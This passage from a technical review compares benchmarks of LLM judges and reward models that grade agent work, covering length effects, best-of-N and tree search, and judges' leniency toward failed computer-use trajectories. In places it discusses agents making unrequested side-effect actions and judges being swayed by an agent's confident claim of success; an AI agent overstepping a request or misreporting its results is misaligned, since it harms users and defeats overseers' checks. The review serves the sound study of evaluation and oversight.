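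The planning splits are a better guide, because they keep the kind of task roughly the same. On tasks with one message, the judges' average accuracy fell from 77.7% on the easy tasks to 67.1% on the hard ones, while the scalar models' average fell only from 69.7% to 68.1%. On tasks with several messages, both types lost 8 to 10 points. The hard tasks also have more complex constraints, so length may not be the cause. The hard tasks' trajectories average only about 4,300 tokens with one message and 6,500 with several, so accuracy drops well below 32,000 tokens.

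*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studied length more directly. Each item in its benchmark has a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two or more answers, and the evaluator must pick the best answer or rank them. The table gives pairwise accuracy for some of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 56.5 | 80.9 |
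| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 32.8 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9 | 23.4 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on long inputs | 60.3 | 53.3 | 87.0 |

A score near 0 is so far below chance that the evaluator almost certainly gave no usable verdict. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs evaluators often ignored the required answer format. Others wrote an explanation that favoured one answer and then chose the other. These failures are little evidence of whether an evaluator could recognise the better answer.

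The training had two stages. The first taught the models to follow the format and attend to the relevant parts of the context, and it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 25.2% to 67.8% at 128,000 tokens. The second rewarded explanations that matched the verdict and added 19 points. At 4,000 tokens, the two stages together added only 6 points. Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B did better on the longest inputs than on shorter ones, which suggests the longest pairs were easier to judge for a model that could handle them.

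Unusable answers could also explain scores well below 50% on Plan-RewardBench, such as Llama-3.2-8B's 36.2%. Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers were unusable or how they counted them.

### Choosing among several attempts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether evaluators that score well on Plan-RewardBench are useful in practice. One agent, Qwen3-32B, made four attempts at each task in BFCL v4, a tool-use test, and each evaluator chose one of the four. The ceiling is the score of a perfect evaluator, which would choose a successful attempt whenever there was one.

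| Selection | Plan-RewardBench | BFCL | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 49.3 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7 | 49.4 | 1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.5 | 52.1 | 23% |
| RRM-32B | 66.5 | 52.4 | 25% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9 | 54.2 | 40% |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 55.1 | 48% |
| Perfect choice | – | 61.5 | 100% |

In a simple model, the evaluator picks one of the four attempts through a knockout tournament. If only one attempt succeeded, it must win two comparisons, so an evaluator with pairwise accuracy a picks it with probability a². For a = 0.7 that is 49%, compared with 25% for a random choice. This improvement is 32% of what a perfect evaluator would gain over random choice. If three attempts succeeded, the evaluator picks the failed one only if that attempt wins both its comparisons. At the same accuracy, the evaluator then picks a successful attempt 91% of the time,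 compared with 75% for a random choice, and achieves 64% of the possible gain.

Qwen-Plus's 48% falls between these figures, so its benchmark score is a reasonable guide to how useful it was. For an accuracy of 66.5%, the same calculation gives a range of 26% to 55%, and Skywork-Reward-V2 was slightly below it. A 3.5-point difference on Plan-RewardBench therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why Qwen-Plus gained twice as much.

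The type of evaluator may be part of the reason. The two best selectors are both large Qwen judges, and the next two are reward models. The Qwen judges can't have benefited from favouring their own family, because all four attempts came from the same agent. Wang and colleagues didn't test Inf-ORM, a scalar model with almost the same benchmark score as Qwen-Plus. Including it would have helped to separate the effect of evaluator type from that of benchmark score.

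They also suspect, but didn't test, that judges would be less reliable in reinforcement learning if they had to score each trajectory on its own. The scalar models always scored trajectories this way, and the best of them did about as well as the best judges.

Guiding a search demands more of an evaluator than choosing among finished attempts. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate the evaluator has to be. In their tests, a language model wrote database queries and short programs for maths problems. They controlled the accuracy of a simulated evaluator by giving it the correct answer and inverting its score with a fixed probability.

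They compared best-of-N selection with methods that included tree search, which builds a program one piece at a time and extends the highest-scoring partial programs. Best-of-N results improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than the other methods when the evaluator was up to 80% accurate, and overtook them only at about 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower.

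Tree search needs a better evaluator because the evaluator's mistakes accumulate. If a search has to choose the right branch five times in a row and can't go back, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time will choose correctly all five times in 59% of cases, compared with 17% for one that is right 70% of the time.

Real evaluators at the time were often not accurate enough even for best-of-N. GPT-3.5 recognised the correct query in 67.0% of pairs from Spider, a set of database questions. When it chose among five queries, 58.3% of its choices were right, compared with 62.3% for the writing model's most likely query. When GPT-3.5 could also see whether each query ran and what it returned, its accuracy on pairs rose to 90.0%, and 67.0% of its chosen queries were right. Even then, tree search did no better than best-of-N.

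The models in that study are now old, and the 90% threshold doesn't carry over directly to Plan-RewardBench. Many of its pairs are near misses, so an evaluator that scores 70% there may be more accurate on the ordinary mix of good and bad steps that an agent proposes. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that search works best with a reliable check on the final result or a very accurate evaluator. In mathematics and programming, where software can check answers or run tests, search often improves results by 10% to 40% over a single attempt. Agents usually get more mixed feedback, and a search that relies on an evaluator to fill the gaps will also act on the evaluator's mistakes.

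## Judging coherent work that does not meet the request

Plan-RewardBench's planning pairs mostly test whether evaluators notice repeated calls or excessive text, and reveal little about whether they can recognise competent work that does not meet the request. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by pairing a recording of competent work on a computer with a slightly different request.

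### Swapping the instructions

Professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differ in one requirement. They carried out both tasks while software recorded every action and a screenshot of every step. Each pair therefore gives four combinations of an instruction and a recording.

| | Recording of task A | Recording of task B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | Meets the request | Fails the request |
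| Instruction B | Fails the request | Meets the request |

A judge receives one recording and one instruction at a time and decides whether the work succeeded. The same recording is a success with one instruction and a failure with the other, so the judge can't determine success from clear steps and a tidy finish alone. A judge that ignored the instruction would give the same verdict both times and be right in only one of the two cases.

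One of the failures is a 115-step recording of someone making a logo with Inkscape, a drawing program, and GIMP, an image editor. The logo was supposed to have a triangular accent, but a pentagon is on the canvas at step 38 and is still in the finished image at step 105. The person recolours and exports the image as requested. A judge that checked only whether each step followed sensibly from the last would miss the mistake, because finding it requires comparing the shape with the request.

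The annotators produced 425 pairs, which gave 850 recordings and 1,700 combinations. Reviewers kept all 850 swapped combinations but removed 327 of the matched ones because of unresolved concerns. That left 1,373 items, with 523 positives (the work meets the request) and 850 negatives. The recordings from the removed combinations still appear in the negatives, so 38% of the negatives use a recording that may have faults of its own. A judge could reject one of these without noticing the swapped requirement.

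The recordings are long, with a median of 121 steps and a maximum of 358, and most tasks involve two applications. Lù and colleagues tested how accurately Qwen 3.6 27B could judge from only part of this material. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on positives and on negatives. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

| What the judge received | Positives accepted | Negatives rejected | Balanced accuracy |
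|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and actions, no instruction | 246 of 251 | 0 of 273 | 49.0% |
| Instruction and final screenshot | 104 of 251 | 155 of 273 | 49.1% |
| Instruction and actions, no screenshots | 205 of 251 | 92 of 273 | 57.7% |

Without the instruction, the model accepted nearly everything, so any faults in the doubtful recordings were not obvious enough to make it reject them. Even with the instruction, it did no better than chance from the final screenshot alone and needed evidence from earlier in the recording.

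Because people made the recordings, they contain no written reasoning or closing claim of success that could mislead a judge. But they are also unlike the work of agents, which can get stuck in loops, crash or gradually drift away from the task. AgentHorizon tests whether judges detect near misses, so a good score doesn't show that they would detect those other failures.

### Similar averages, opposite errors

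Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for development and divided the other 1,211 by difficulty. Three open-weight models each judged every item eight times. If at most 18 of the 24 verdicts matched the label, the item went into the hard subset, which has 227 positives and 301 negatives. The table gives results for some of the judges, in percent. Judges with tools could search the recording, while the others received all of it at once.

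| Judge | Tools | Positives accepted, hard | Negatives rejected, hard | Balanced accuracy, hard | Balanced accuracy, easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 70.0 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 76.7 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 94.6 |
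| Qwen 3.6 27B | Yes | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | No | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 67.4 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No | 85.9 | 47.2 | 66.5 | 94.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 61.7 | 31.9 | 46.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | 63.0 | 57.1 | 60.1 | 86.6 |

GPT-5.5 with tools had the highest balanced accuracy on the hard subset, 80.9%, followed by Qwen 3.6 27B without tools at 77.6%. The gap could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points if the two judges' errors are independent. But the judges made different kinds of errors. GPT-5.5 rejected 28% of the positives and accepted 10% of the negatives, while Qwen rejected 6% of the positives and accepted 38.5% of the negatives.

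The difference matters when a developer uses a judge to filter training data. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, 200 of which succeed, and the judges have the same error rates as on the hard subset. GPT-5.5 would keep 144 successes and 80 failures, so 64% of the training examples would be successes. Qwen would keep 188 successes and 308 failures, so only 38% would be. If the developer instead used the judges to measure the agent's 20% success rate, the estimate would be 22% with GPT-5.5 and 50% with Qwen.

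These figures are pessimistic because ordinary attempts would include easier cases. The scores also depend on how Lù and colleagues chose the hard subset. One of the three models that sorted the items was a larger Qwen model, which may have put the Qwen judges at a disadvantage if models in the same family make similar mistakes. But the ranking of the judges hardly changed when each model sorted the items alone, with correlations of at least 0.963 between versions.

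Selecting items on which models disagree with the label also concentrates any wrong labels in the hard subset. There is no measure of how often independent annotators would agree on the labels, and some are debatable. In one item labelled positive, the instruction asks for a copy of a code repository in a named folder. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the work because, according to its explanation, the copy was in the program's default folder instead. GPT-5.5 accepted it, in line with the label. If Claude was right about the location, a strict user might agree with its verdict.

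### Critical mistakes, side effects and misunderstandings

AgentHorizon has three categories of failure. In a critical mistake, the work misses the main goal, as with the pentagon. In a bad side effect, the work achieves the goal, but an unrequested action causes harm, cost or exposure. In one 195-step example, the person also publishes changelog content that the user didn't ask for. In a misunderstanding, the work gets a detail or constraint wrong without such harm, and a small correction would fix it.

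Judges had to name the failure category whenever they rejected an item. The table shows the percentage of failures in each category, across the whole benchmark, that judges with tools both rejected and categorised correctly.

| Judge | Critical mistakes | Bad side effects | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7 | 24.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 7.3 | 87.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 12.1 | 71.4 |
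| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4 | 5.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

A judge can reject a side effect but put it in the wrong category, so the low figures for side effects don't mean that the judges accepted most of them. GPT-5.5 accepted only about 30 of the 301 negatives in the hard subset. Since 107 of those negatives were side effects, it must have rejected at least about 77 side effects. Yet it named only 56 correctly in the whole benchmark, so it must often have put the ones it rejected in the wrong category.

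The division by difficulty better shows which failures are hard to detect, because it depends only on whether the verdict was right. About 52% of the side effects and 48% of the misunderstandings were in the hard subset, compared with 20% of the critical mistakes. The three sorting models were evidently better at noticing a missed goal than a broken constraint or an unwanted action.

In one side-effect case, someone updates a project in Trello, a task-management program, and then, without being asked to, posts to a Slack channel that reaches all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work, while GPT-5.5 rejected it. A judge that checked only for the requested output would have found it and missed the unrequested post.

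### Reading everything or searching the recording

Without tools, a judge received every action and screenshot in a single prompt. Lù and colleagues shrank the screenshots to 512 by 332 pixels and, for some models, combined them in groups of four. With tools, the judge worked as an agent that read a text log of the actions and selected which screenshots to open.

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on the hard subset from 68.6% to 80.9%, and the model improved on both positives and negatives. They lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's balanced accuracy from 77.6% to 70.4%. With tools, Qwen rejected slightly more of the negatives but accepted only 75.3% of the positives, down from 93.8%. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro also became stricter.

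Perhaps some judges became stricter because they didn't look at enough of the recording. A judge that hasn't found the screenshot confirming a requirement may conclude that the work doesn't meet it. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 11.9 screenshots per recording, compared with 6.0 for Qwen and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. But looking at more screenshots isn't enough by itself, because Gemini opened 30.2 and its balanced accuracy hardly changed.

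Scores also varied with the software that provided the tools. GPT-5.5 scored 80.9% with Codex and 77.2% with OpenCode. Qwen scored 71.6% with Codex, 70.4% with OpenCode and 51.2% with OpenHands, all below its score without tools. Part of GPT-5.5's gain from tools may come from seeing sharper images, since the shrunken screenshots could make small text unreadable.

The choice of the hard subset could have exaggerated Qwen's loss from using tools. The three models that sorted the items also used tools, so the items they got wrong might be particularly difficult for other judges that use them. On the easier subset, where this effect should favour judges with tools, Qwen still scored higher without them (96.0% vs 93.6%), and GPT-5.5 again scored higher with them (92.6% vs 84.4%).

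### Failures by real agents

An earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench (2025), tested judges on the work of actual agents, using 1,302 expert-labelled trajectories from four models doing web tasks. Its main finding, as summarised in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), is that no judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the trajectories that any judge accepted were failures.

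Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, so this result isn't directly comparable with balanced accuracy. In the filtering example, GPT-5.5's precision is 64% when 20% of attempts succeed, but it would be 88% if half did. Measured precision also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 to be failures. If they are right, some of the trajectories that the judges seemed to accept correctly were also failures, and the true precision was even lower.

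*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 new trajectories from agents working on websites, Windows, Ubuntu Linux and Android. Three annotators independently labelled each trajectory a success or a failure, and senior reviewers settled disagreements, giving 440 successes and 579 failures. The researchers then tested 27 models as judges, showing each the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

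OSReward's hard subset has 284 trajectories, about 70% of which are failures. Unlike AgentHorizon's hard subset, it comes mostly from cases on which the human annotators disagreed. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Judge | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, hard | Successes accepted, hard | Failures rejected, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
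| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0 | 57.0 | 86.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7 | 39.4 | 97.7 | 14.1 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 57.6 |

The best judge scored 69.7% on the hard subset. A judge that rejected everything would have scored at least as well, although its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. Over the full set, the models accepted a failure about three times as often as they rejected a success. In two thirds of all errors, a model accepted an incomplete task.

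Sun, Cheng and colleagues attribute this leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by an average of 7.2 points, while varying which screenshots the judges received changed it by less than half a point. But removing only the reasoning lowered it by just 1.8 points, so most of the benefit of the text came from the record of actions. Confident closing claims may still mislead judges in particular cases, but they can't fully explain the leniency, because AgentHorizon's recordings contain no such claims and Qwen 3.6 27B still accepted 38.5% of the hard negatives.

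Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a cheaper judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, from Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it first on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on, then with reinforcement learning focused on failures that looked like successes. Judging the full set costs $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B, compared with about $45 with GPT-5.5.

Training raised accuracy on the hard subset from 39.4% to 60.2%, mostly by making the model stricter, which helps because most trajectories in that subset are failures. The model rejected 57.6% of the failures, up from 14.1%, but accepted 66.3% of the successes, down from 97.7%. Balanced accuracy therefore rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. Agreement between judges is also an imperfect source of labels, because judges tend to make mistakes on the same trajectories.

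### Finding evidence and interpreting it

A judge can fail to find the relevant evidence, or find it but fail to connect it to the request. The main difficulty in the pentagon example is finding the right screenshot. In the Slack example, the log shows the post, but the judge has to recognise that the user didn't ask for it.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a more thorough search for evidence helps. Its system inspects the recording, lists the requirements in the request and looks for evidence on each one. It doesn't accept the agent's own claim as proof. Using Gemini 3 Flash, it scored 70.4% on OSReward's hard subset, compared with 57.4% when the same model judged in a single pass. More screenshots improved the single-pass judge's accuracy, but it stayed below VeriCUA's.

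Here too, balanced accuracy rose much less, from 64.8% to 68.3%. Together, the figures imply that the judge rejected about 74% of failures, up from 46%, but accepted only about 63% of successes, down from 84%. The search made the judge much stricter but only slightly better at telling success from failure.

The benefit was clearer when the system could inspect the computer after the agent had finished. A screenshot can show edited text that the agent never saved, but checking the file shows whether it was saved. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, the single-pass judge accepted 69.7% of the successes and 15.4% of the failures, while VeriCUA accepted 87.9% and 7.7%, respectively. Some errors in judging recordings may therefore reflect missing evidence, which more reasoning cannot supply.

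Experiments by Rosset and colleagues suggest that how a judge interprets the request also matters. Their Universal Verifier writes its criteria from the request alone, before it sees the trajectory, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones and checks separately for side effects. The table compares it with an older judge, WebVoyager, on 106 web trajectories labelled by outside annotators. The last column gives each judge's kappa with the human labels.

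| Judge | Model | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 12% | 60% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 18% | 28% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 31% | 8% | 0.58 |

A stronger model improved the older judge, and using a different procedure with that same model added a similar gain. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better criteria accounted for roughly half of the improvement during development. The estimate is rough, and the procedure changed in several ways at once. WebVoyager, for example, doesn't receive the full list of actions. Still, the estimate suggests that working out what the request requires can matter as much as finding the right screenshot.

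People have similar difficulties. When the annotators saw the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have misled some of them, but Rosset and colleagues report that it mostly helped annotators notice failures they had missed.

### Ranking work that succeeds

All these verdicts separate success from failure, so they don't show whether a judge can tell a good successful plan from a wasteful one. OSReward partly addresses this with human ratings of its 440 successful trajectories for efficiency (how direct the agent's path was) and alignment (whether the agent stayed within the request). An agent that accidentally archives an email and then restores it loses half of the one point available for alignment.

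Sun, Cheng and colleagues calculated how often a judge gave the higher rating to the better of two trajectories, counting ties as half. This resembles pairwise accuracy, except that the two trajectories usually come from different tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score across efficiency and alignment, at 66.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 65.6%. A judge that gave every trajectory the same rating would score 50%.

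The judges were generally worse at rating alignment than efficiency. Sun, Cheng and colleagues measured how often the ratings themselves were right, giving each level equal weight, and GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% for efficiency and 58.7% for alignment. Judges tended to give the top alignment rating whatever the agent had done, perhaps because actions outside the request are harder to spot in the record than wasted steps.

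The efficiency and alignment ratings don't cover everything that makes one successful plan better than another. Plans A and C for the conference trip could both get full marks on both ratings, although plan C costs €10 more.
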